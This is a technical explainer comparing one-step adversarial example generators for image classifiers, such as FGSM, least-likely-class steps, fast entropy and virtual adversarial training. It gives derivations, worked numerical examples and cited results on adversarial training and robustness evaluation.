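# One-step adversarial example generators compared: loss-increasing steps, target-class steps and gradient normalisation

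## One-step perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. It is usually a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that an image classifier now puts in the wrong class. In adversarial training, developers generate such examples throughout training and fit the model to them with their correct labels. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the most reliable defences.

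Every training update needs new perturbations, so generating them must take little compute. A one-step generator makes each one from a single gradient computation. Generators differ in which label they use to compute the gradient (for example, the true label or a class to which the model gives a low probability) and in how they scale the gradient to an allowed size.

### From an image to a gradient

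A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck. The softmax probabilities are then about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the labelled class's probability, so it is about 0.35 if the label is "cat" and 3.35 if the label is "truck".

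Training lowers this loss by changing the model's weights. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The same calculation, continued back to the image, gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the image. An attacker changes the image while keeping the weights fixed.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation. Its meaning depends on the choice of norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, the L2 norm is the straight-line length, and the L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute value. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0), these norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

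The norms differ much more for a real image. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. With the numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common L∞ budget is 8/255, which limits the change in each number to about 3% of its range. Some papers write the same budget as 8, on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of 96. Changing three of the numbers from 0 to 1 gives almost the same L2 norm, 1.73, but an L∞ norm of 1, about thirty times the budget.

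### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and 𝔼 for the average over the data. The inner part finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss, with the weights fixed. The outer part chooses the weights to minimise the average of these worst-case losses. The formulation is appealing because, if the worst-case loss at an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget is harmful, whichever attack is used to search for one.

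Finding the true maximum is NP-hard (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*), so in practice training uses an attack that gets reasonably close. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole problem, so one can find that perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step. Modern networks aren't smooth in the required sense, and no attack is sure to reach the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily when they trained this way. However, the argument depends on finding a perturbation close to the worst one, which a one-step generator may not do.

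Their own attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard multi-step attack. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, clips any value that has moved outside the budget, and repeats from the new point. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 under a budget of 8. To check how good the loss maxima found by PGD were, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. This is decent evidence that gradient methods won't find perturbations with much higher loss, though it doesn't rule out isolated ones.

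### One gradient in place of a search

A one-step generator skips the search and extrapolates from the clean image. Close to x, the loss behaves roughly like a linear function:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

where g is the gradient with respect to the input, and g·δ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The maximum of the right-hand side is easy to write down. Under an L∞ budget, every number should move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, however small its entry in the gradient. With g = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.35. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Under an L2 budget, the best move is along g itself, scaled to length ε.

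A one-step perturbation is exact if the gradient is constant across the whole budget, ε. For a deep network, its accuracy depends on the size of ε. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was often linear enough at small ε for FGSM's result to be close to PGD's, but that the networks they trained on FGSM examples at large ε had no robustness to PGD.

The one-step approximation saves training time. An ordinary training update takes one gradient computation, for the weights. One-step adversarial training takes two, one for the perturbation and one for the weights. Training with a 7-step attack takes 8 and with a 10-step attack 11, which is 4 and 5.5 times as many as one-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed one-step and multi-step training on CIFAR-10 with the same engineering speed-ups. Their best one-step recipe took 12 minutes and 7-step PGD took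 69, a wider gap than the gradient count alone would give. The PGD-trained model was more robust, with 50.7% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 46.1% for the one-step model. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still justifies one-step training on the grounds that it takes less computation.

### Where the generators came from

Christian Szegedy and co-workers described adversarial examples in 2013 and trained on them, but they made each one with an optimisation too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced that optimisation with FGSM. Their reasoning started from linear models. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the right direction changes the output by εmn. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many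 inputs there are, but its effect grows with n, so many invisible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. They suspected that deep networks are linear enough to have the same weakness.

FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a maxout neural network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST handwritten digits. The same kind of model, trained with equal weight on the loss for clean and FGSM images, misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images. Later work showed that FGSM is a lenient test of a model trained on FGSM images.

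The normalised step goes back to *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015), which looks for the perturbation within an L2 budget that most changes the model's predicted probabilities. This requires no label, so it also works on unlabelled data. The change in the prediction has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. The method therefore takes the gradient at a tiny random displacement and rescales it to length ε. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) gives both versions that use the true label, a sign step for L∞ and the gradient divided by its L2 norm for L2, and derives them from the same linearised loss.

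*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the least likely class as a target. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photograph, raising the loss on the true label can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability produces more obvious mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. The attack in that paper took many steps. Later the same year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reduced it to one step, compared it with other one-step methods for training, and sorted the methods into two families.

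Loss-increasing steps change an image to raise the loss on its true or predicted label, or to raise the model's uncertainty. They include FGSM and the variants that divide the gradient by a norm.

Target-class steps change an image to raise the probability of one chosen class. That class may be the one with the lowest predicted probability ("step l.l.") or a random one ("step rnd."), and neither choice requires the true label.

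### Testing a model, and being misled

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients. It is black-box if the attacker has only partial information about the model. Black-box attackers often rely on transfer, where a perturbation made on their own model also fools the target.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Any one attack gives only an upper limit on it, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

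*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make such numbers comparable. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, a black-box search that doesn't use gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. The drop was more than 10% for 13 models.

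Some of those defences had suffered from gradient masking, in which a model's local gradients mislead attacks even though harmful perturbations still exist nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes gradient masking as one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later breaks.

In the cat photograph example, multiplying all three logits by 1,000 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but the probability of "cat" becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. A gradient attack then fails, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

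*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists signs that a model's gradients may be unreliable. One sign is that a one-step or black-box attack does more damage than a multi-step white-box attack, which should be stronger. Another is that an attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the size of the perturbation.

One-step training can cause something similar by itself. Wong and colleagues coined the term catastrophic overfitting for a sudden loss of multi-step robustness during one-step training, while one-step accuracy stays high or rises. In a CIFAR-10 run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed at ε = 8/255, it happened around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy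 would have thought that the model had suddenly become much more robust. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) still treat preventing catastrophic overfitting as the main task for one-step methods.

The best-known remedy is a random start, adding noise to the image before computing the gradient. It requires no extra gradient computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used it in an attack, to move away from the sharply curved loss surface near the image before linearising. Wong and colleagues used it in training, with noise drawn from the whole budget. At larger budgets it does not reliably prevent the collapse.

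### As a training signal and as a test

A generator can be used to train a model or to test one, but working well for one use is weak evidence that it will work well for the other.

When a model is tested, its weights are fixed and the attack only has to find the harmful perturbations that exist, so computation time hardly matters. Wong and colleagues tested their models with 50 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. That takes 500 gradient computations per image, which is practical once per test image but far too slow at every training update. Their one-step generator would have made a poor test, because a single linear step misses much of what PGD finds, but training on its examples produced a model that kept 46.1% accuracy under the same PGD attack.

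During training, the weights change in response to the generator, and Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this can lower the one-step loss in two ways. The model can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget does much harm. Or its loss surface can curve near the training images until the linear approximation is poor, and the generator then produces weak perturbations even though strong ones still exist. The training objective doesn't distinguish these outcomes, since the loss on one-step examples is low in both. So FGSM may expose many errors in an undefended network and still be a poor choice for training. Generators that use the true label can also cause label leaking, in which the perturbation itself helps the model recover that label. Kurakin and colleagues advised against using such generators to evaluate robustness. After one-step training, a high score on one-step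 examples is therefore ambiguous, and checking whether the model is robust requires a multi-step attack or perturbations transferred from another model.

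## Theory: which label or score the step follows

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tried seven gradient-based one-step generators. Five of them move every number in the image by ε according to the sign of a gradient. They differ only in the quantity behind that gradient:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{FGSM:}\quad & x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)\\
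\text{FGSM-pred:}\quad & x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,\hat y)\big)\\
\text{Fast entropy:}\quad & x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(x)\big)\\
\text{Step l.l.:}\quad & x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y_{LL})\big)\\
\text{Step rnd.:}\quad & x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y_{rnd})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

y is the true label, ŷ is the class with the highest predicted probability, y_LL is the class with the lowest, and y_rnd is a class drawn at random. L(x, k) is the cross-entropy loss for label k, which is −log p_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely.

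The target-class steps have a minus sign because a lower loss on a class means a higher probability for it.

### One expression for all five

The image affects the loss and the entropy only through the logits. By the chain rule, every gradient in the list above is therefore a weighted sum of the same ingredients:

$$g=\sum_k w_k\,\nabla_x z_k$$

where z_k is the logit of class k and ∇ₓz_k is the list of changes to the image that would raise it. The logit gradients belong to the network, and all five generators share them. Choosing a label or a score only sets the weights w_k, one number per class. A positive weight means that the step tries to raise that class's logit, and a negative weight means that it tries to lower it.

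For the cross-entropy loss with label y, the weights come from writing the loss in terms of the logits:

$$L=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to z_k gives e^{z_k} divided by the sum, which is the softmax probability p_k. The first term contributes −1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so the weight on class k is p_k − 1 if k is the label and p_k otherwise. FGSM uses the true label and FGSM-pred uses the predicted one. A target-class step reverses the sign, so the target class gets 1 − p_k and every other class gets −p_k.

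The entropy takes one more line. Raising z_k changes every probability, because they have to add up to 1. The change in p_j is p_j(1 − p_j) if j = k and −p_j p_k otherwise. Putting this into the derivative of H gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k(\log p_k+1)+p_k\sum_j p_j(\log p_j+1)=-p_k(\log p_k+H)$$

since the sum equals 1 − H. The same derivative turns up in current work on language models, where the classes are possible next words or word fragments. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives it in this form, and *STARE* (2026) rewrites it as p_k times the gap between −log p_k and H. The quantity −log p_k is the surprisal of class k, and H is the average surprisal. Fast entropy therefore raises the logits of classes that are more surprising than average and lowers the rest. The dividing line is a probability of e^{−H}.

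In all of these cases the weights add up to zero, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With only two classes, the gradient is therefore always a multiple of the difference between the two logit gradients. Taking the sign removes the size of that multiple. FGSM-pred, fast entropy and step l.l. then produce exactly the same perturbation unless the two classes are exactly tied, and FGSM does too whenever the prediction is correct.

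Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM with a two-class case. Logistic regression has a single weight vector, so the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation within the L∞ budget. At ε = 0.25, it raised their model's error rate when classifying handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They point out that with more than two classes, one perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights at once. The generator then has to favour some classes over others, so the choice of label starts to matter.

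### A three-class example

Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of about 0.80. If class 1 is the true class, FGSM and FGSM-pred use the same label and therefore the same weights, (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Both methods lower the logit of the true class and raise the other two in proportion to their probabilities.

The effect of the weights is easiest to see in a network whose three inputs are its three logits. Each logit then moves in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The last two columns of the table give the probability of the true class after a step with ε = 0.1.

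| Generator | Weights if class 1 is true | Weights if class 2 is true | Class 1 true: probability, from 0.70 | Class 2 true: probability, from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | 0.656 | 0.170 |
| FGSM-pred | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | unchanged | 0.656 | 0.229 |
| Fast entropy | (−0.31, 0.16, 0.15) | unchanged | 0.656 | 0.229 |
| Step l.l. | (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) | unchanged | 0.685 | 0.196 |
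| Step rnd., class 2 drawn | (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) | unchanged | 0.670 | 0.234 |

When class 1 is true, step l.l. does the least damage. It puts a large weight on class 3 but lowers the logit of class 2, the nearest rival, by as much as that of class 1, so the gap between classes 1 and 2 stays the same. A step towards an unlikely class has a large logit gap to close, and it does not push the network towards the easiest mistake, which here is class 2.

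If class 2 is true instead, the network has misclassified the image. Only FGSM uses the true label, so it changes its weights to push class 2 down further. FGSM-pred still pushes down class 1 and raises the others, which now moves the image towards the right answer, with the true class going from 0.20 to 0.229. Fast entropy does the same. This makes the perturbed image an easier training example than the clean one. It can happen often early in training, when most predictions are wrong.

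Fast entropy looks almost the same as FGSM-pred in this example, but the two differ when the leading classes are close. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the dividing line e^{−H} is about 0.42. Fast entropy then has weights of about (−0.08, −0.03, 0.11), so it pushes down both leading classes and raises the least likely one. FGSM-pred has weights (−0.5, 0.45, 0.05), so it mainly raises the second most likely class. Fast entropy's weights also shrink to zero as the prediction approaches uniform, because entropy is then close to its maximum. With three equally likely classes, FGSM's weight on the true class is still −2/3.

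The weights in Step rnd. depend on which class is drawn. If the draw includes every class, it will sometimes pick the true one, for about one image in a thousand on ImageNet and one in ten on CIFAR-10. The weights are then the exact reverse of FGSM's. Averaged over all possible draws, before taking the sign, the weight on class k is 1/K − p_k, where K is the number of classes. On average, a random target therefore pushes the prediction towards uniform, much as fast entropy does, though each perturbation pushes it towards one class.

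In real networks, unlike this one, the logit gradients of similar classes overlap, so raising "husky" tends to raise "malamute" as well, and each pixel's direction depends on the whole weighted sum. The weights describe which logits each generator is meant to raise or lower, but how much one step changes them depends on the network.

### What happens when the prediction is confident

A trained classifier predicts most of its training images correctly and with high confidence. Suppose it gives three classes probabilities of 0.999, 0.0008 and 0.0002, and class 1 is the true class. FGSM's weights are (−0.001, 0.0008, 0.0002), and fast entropy's are about (−0.0074, 0.0057, 0.0017). Step l.l.'s weights are (−0.999, −0.0008, 0.9998), which are about a thousand times as large as FGSM's overall.

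Cross-entropy is nearly flat once the labelled class has almost all the probability, because there is hardly any loss left to remove. The absolute weights for label y add up to 2(1 − p_y), which goes to zero as p_y goes to 1. For a target class t, they add up to 2(1 − p_t). If t is the least likely of K classes, p_t is at most 1/K, so with ten classes the total is at least 1.8, however confident the network is.

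Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, state a theorem about target-class steps. When a network gives some other class at least 0.9 probability, the gradient for the target is approximately the difference between two logit gradients, so a step lowers the current class's logit and raises the target's. Once the network confidently predicts the target, the gradient vanishes, which limits multi-step attacks because they continue after they have succeeded. A one-step generator computes its only gradient at the clean image, so only the first case matters for step l.l.

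The gradient's overall size usually doesn't affect a sign step, because FGSM moves each number by the full ε whether the gradient is large or tiny. In the confident example, dividing FGSM's weights by 0.001 gives (−1, 0.8, 0.2), and both sets of weights produce gradients with the same sign at every pixel. Dividing the gradient by its norm also removes its overall size. The sign steps still differ in direction, since FGSM moves towards the most likely rival classes and step l.l. towards the least likely class.

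The exception is the rounding problem from the cat photograph example. If the gradient rounds to zero, its sign is also zero and the image doesn't change. Suppose a network has one serious rival class and the software computes the loss directly from the logits in standard 32-bit numbers. The weight on the true class rounds to zero when its logit leads the rival's by about 17, and the weight on the rival rounds to zero at a lead of about 100. A confidence of 99.9% needs a lead of only about 7, so the problem mostly affects networks whose training has inflated their logits.

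Defensive distillation, proposed in 2015, is the standard case. Developers train a network with its logits divided by a large constant, called the temperature, and remove the division at test time. The network learns large logits to compensate, so its softmax outputs at test time are practically 1 and 0. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained such a network at a temperature of 30 to distinguish two randomly chosen MNIST digits. Its logits were roughly 15 times as large as those of an ordinary network. It still classified most images correctly under FGSM, but a one-step sign attack towards the other digit fooled it.

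This result was unexpected, since with two classes, moving away from one is moving towards the other. In exact arithmetic, the two attacks would have produced identical perturbations. They differed only because of rounding, which had taken FGSM's weights to zero and the weight on the target to 1. The result shows that a failed FGSM attack may be no evidence of robustness. It shows an advantage for target classes only on networks with extreme logits, and doesn't suggest that a target class gives a better direction.

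Katzir and Elovici go much further and conclude that blocking targeted attacks would require a network to lose its ability to learn, because both use the same strong gradient, but their proof doesn't support this. It covers only the weights w_k, whereas the input gradient is those weights multiplied by the logit gradients ∇ₓz_k. A network can keep the large weights on wrong labels that it needs for learning and still have logits that change little when the image changes slightly, which is what adversarial training aims for.

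Training can also produce extreme confidence by accident. *SOAR* (2020) proposes a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, meant to imitate adversarial training. It reports that some versions produced models with nearly 100% confidence in their predictions, which leaves a gradient attack with no usable gradient.

One remedy is to skip the softmax and differentiate the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which Croce and Hein discuss as an alternative to cross-entropy, is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, so increasing it effectively targets the most confusing class. In the three-class example, its weights are (−1, 1, 0) at any level of confidence. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) tests this loss in place of cross-entropy on networks that average over many random draws of their weights. It made the attack stronger on one type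 of model but not on a Bayesian neural network, whose output is by definition a probability, so going back to the logits distorts the gradient.

### Virtual adversarial training

All five generators use either a single class or a summary of the probabilities. Virtual adversarial training (Miyato et al.) instead uses the model's whole prediction on the clean input as the label.

The perturbation should change this prediction as much as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the clean prediction and q is the prediction after a perturbation r, the divergence is

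$$D(r)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. With p held fixed, the weight on the logit of class k is q_k − p_k, as *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) derives for another purpose. This is the cross-entropy formula with p in place of a one-hot label. Virtual adversarial training uses all the predicted probabilities, while FGSM-pred uses only the most likely class as its label.

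At the clean image, q equals p, so every weight is zero and so is the gradient. The method therefore takes its gradient at a small random displacement. Swapping p and q in the divergence wouldn't help, because the gradient would still be zero at the clean image. Taking the sign of the gradient or dividing it by a norm wouldn't help either.

The divergence still rises faster in some directions than in others, and Miyato and colleagues use this. Near the clean image,

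$$D(r)\approx\tfrac12\,r^{\top}M\,r$$

where M is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of D. Among perturbations with an L2 norm of ε, the one that raises this expression most points along the dominant eigenvector of M, the direction in which D curves upwards most sharply. For an image with 3,072 numbers, M has more than nine million entries, so computing it at every training step is out of the question.

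They avoid this problem with power iteration, which finds a dominant eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix M and rescaling the result. To estimate the product without knowing M, they take a random direction d of length 1, move the image a tiny amount ξ along it (10⁻⁶ in their experiments), and compute the gradient of D there. Since the gradient at the clean image is zero, the gradient at ξd is approximately ξ times Md. Rescaling this gradient to length ε gives the perturbation.

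In the three-class example, suppose the random displacement raises the logit of class 2 by 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged. The probabilities move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.6986, 0.2016, 0.0998), so the weights are (−0.0014, 0.0016, −0.0002). The full step then continues towards class 2 and away from class 1. If the random displacement had lowered the logit of class 2, all three weights would have had the opposite sign, and the step would have made the network more certain of class 1. The quadratic approximation gives r and −r the same divergence, so the choice between them depends on the random displacement. A virtual adversarial example may therefore be harder or easier for the network to classify correctly than the clean image.

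Unlike the random start in one-step adversarial training, this displacement is far too small to change the prediction noticeably.

Computing the perturbation with n rounds of power iteration takes n gradient computations. A full training update takes n + 2, because the ordinary loss and the divergence term each need a gradient for the weights. Miyato and colleagues found that more than one round brought no substantial improvement. With one round, an update takes three gradient computations, compared with two for training on FGSM images alone. A plausible reason why one round is enough is that, for K classes, M has curvature in at most K − 1 directions (nine for CIFAR-10), and the first multiplication removes everything in the random vector that lies outside them.

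Comparing virtual adversarial training with training on random perturbations shows how much that one gradient helps. On MNIST, test error was 1.11% for an ordinary network, 0.84% for one trained to keep its predictions stable under random perturbations, and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. Adversarial training with the true label gave 0.79% with the sign step and 0.71% with the L2 step. On CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images, where the method could also use the unlabelled ones, error was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial training.

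All of these are errors on clean images. They are good evidence that the gradient finds a more useful direction than chance does, but they are not evidence of robustness to a multi-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, includes the method but warns that it is meant to produce training samples that make a model locally smooth, not to produce misclassified images.

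### What information enters the step

Kurakin and colleagues recommended avoiding label leaking in robustness tests by replacing the true label with the predicted one or by using Miyato and colleagues' divergence. The table sorts the generators by what a developer must supply to choose the step's direction.

| Generator | Weight on the logit of class k | Information that sets the direction |
|---|---|---|
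| FGSM | p_k, minus 1 for the true label | True label |
| FGSM-pred | p_k, minus 1 for the predicted label | Prediction (most likely class) |
| Fast entropy | −p_k(log p_k + H) | Prediction (all probabilities) |
| Step l.l. | −p_k, plus 1 for the least likely class | Prediction (least likely class) |
| Step rnd. | −p_k, plus 1 for the random class | Neither, for the choice of target |
| Virtual adversarial training | q_k − p_k, at a tiny random displacement | Prediction (all probabilities) and a random direction |

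"Neither" needs a qualification, because Step rnd. picks its target at random but still gives every other class k a weight of −p_k. When the model's prediction is confident and correct, the weight on the true class is therefore close to −1, and the perturbation contains that class's logit gradient at nearly full strength. A generator can thus leave the true label out of its formula and still produce a perturbation from which someone could infer the label.

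On every image that the network classifies correctly, FGSM-pred produces the same perturbation as FGSM and so reveals just as much. The two differ only on misclassified images, where FGSM adds information missing from the network's prediction by using the correct label. These images are important for label leaking because accuracy on perturbed images can exceed accuracy on clean ones only if the network gets some images wrong when they are clean and right when they are perturbed.

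In step l.l., the target class may leak information about the true class. Kurakin and colleagues note that the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one. If "aeroplane" were the least likely class for most dogs and seldom for anything else, a perturbation towards "aeroplane" would indicate that the image shows a dog. Choosing the target at random removes this link between the target and the true class.

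*Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) offers some indirect support for such a pattern. Its defence perturbs the training images with FGSM, records for each true class the wrong class that the network least often assigns to the perturbed images, and uses these fixed pairs to judge whether a new input is credible. But one can always find such pairs, even when the link between the classes is weak, and they describe whole classes, whereas step l.l. picks a target for each image. Experiments are needed to show whether networks learn to exploit the link.

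The derivations leave that open because they describe one gradient of a network with fixed weights. Even the usual training update doesn't account for how the perturbations will change with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the training gradient carries no information about how FGSM's perturbations will change. They also tried smoother perturbations, whose derivatives do carry this information, but these were less useful as a regulariser. In their first paper on the method, Miyato and colleagues found the corresponding derivative so volatile that they left it out, and clean accuracy improved.

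The weights w_k also don't show how training changes the logit gradients they multiply. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, made FGSM images on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and tested them on other networks. One source network had ordinary training and the other had one-step adversarial training. At ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, images from the ordinary network cut the accuracy of another ordinary network to 16.2%, and images from the adversarially trained one cut it to 31.6%. Against an adversarially trained target, the accuracies were 66.7% and 82.7%. The formula was the same for both sources, but the adversarially trained network's perturbations were weaker against both targets. Na and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had turned the gradient at the clean image towards less harmful points.

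## Theory: how the gradient is scaled into a perturbation

Once a generator has a label or score to follow, it computes a gradient g with one entry for each number in the image. Those entries can be of any size, so the generator still has to turn g into a perturbation that fits the budget. Besides the five sign steps, Kurakin and colleagues tried two generators that follow the loss on the true label, as FGSM does, but add a multiple of the gradient itself:

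$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Fast grad } L_2:\quad & x+\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\\
\text{Fast grad } L_\infty:\quad & x+\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}
\end{aligned}
$$

Dividing by a positive number changes the length of a vector but not its direction, so these two perturbations always point the same way. The FGSM perturbation usually points in a different direction.

### The best step under each budget

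Under the linear approximation, a perturbation δ raises the loss by g·δ, which we call the linear gain. The best step maximises the linear gain within the budget, and it depends on the norm that defines the budget.

An L∞ budget limits each entry of δ separately, so the sign step gives the largest first-order gain by moving every entry by the full ε. Entry i contributes ε|g_i|, so the total gain is ε times the L1 norm of g.

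An L2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation δ to ε. The linear gain is the length of the gradient g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ has length ε and points in the same direction as g. The gain is then ε times the L2 norm of g.

Under an L1 budget, moving entry i by one unit uses one unit of the budget and gains |g_i|, so the whole budget should go to the entry with the largest |g_i|. The gain is then ε times the L∞ norm of g.

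In each case the gain is ε times some norm of the gradient. Mathematicians call it the dual norm of the one that defines the budget:

$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} g\cdot\delta$$

The Lp norm covers all three cases. It is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values raised to the power p, and L∞ is the limit for large p. Its dual is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, the best attack within an Lp budget of ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q.

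The step itself comes from balancing gain against cost. Moving entry i slightly further gains |g_i| per unit. It uses up the budget, which limits the sum of |δ_i|^p, at a rate proportional to |δ_i|^(p−1). At the best step the ratio of gain to cost has to be the same for every entry, since otherwise a small transfer between two entries would help. So |δ_i| is proportional to |g_i| to the power 1/(p−1), which equals q − 1. Scaling the result to use the whole budget gives

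$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

With p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the formula is fast grad L2. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and every non-zero entry moves by nearly the same amount. The limit is FGSM. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived this family in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, a year after FGSM appeared. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves the same formula with Hölder's inequality, which bounds g·δ above by ‖δ‖_p‖g‖_q.

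Fast grad L∞ isn't in the family. The best step for an L∞ budget is FGSM, despite what the name "fast grad L∞" suggests. Fast grad L∞ is the longest step along the gradient that fits inside the L∞ budget, so only the largest entry reaches the ε that every entry is allowed.

### A gradient with four entries

Take g = (4, 2, 1, 1) and ε = 1. The L1 norm of g is 8, its L2 norm is √22, or about 4.69, and its L∞ norm is 4.

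| Step | Perturbation | Linear gain | L2 length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Best L4 step | (0.87, 0.69, 0.55, 0.55) | 5.99 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Fast grad L∞ | (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 5.5 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Fast grad L2 | (0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21) | 4.69 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Best L1 step | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast grad L2, stretched to length 2 | (1.71, 0.85, 0.43, 0.43) | 9.38 | 2 | 1.71 |
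| The stretched step, clipped at 1 | (1, 0.85, 0.43, 0.43) | 6.56 | 1.45 | 1 |

FGSM has the largest gain of the first five steps, partly because it is the longest. Scaling fast grad L2 up to FGSM's L2 length of 2 gives it a larger gain than FGSM, but its first entry becomes 1.71, which exceeds the L∞ budget.

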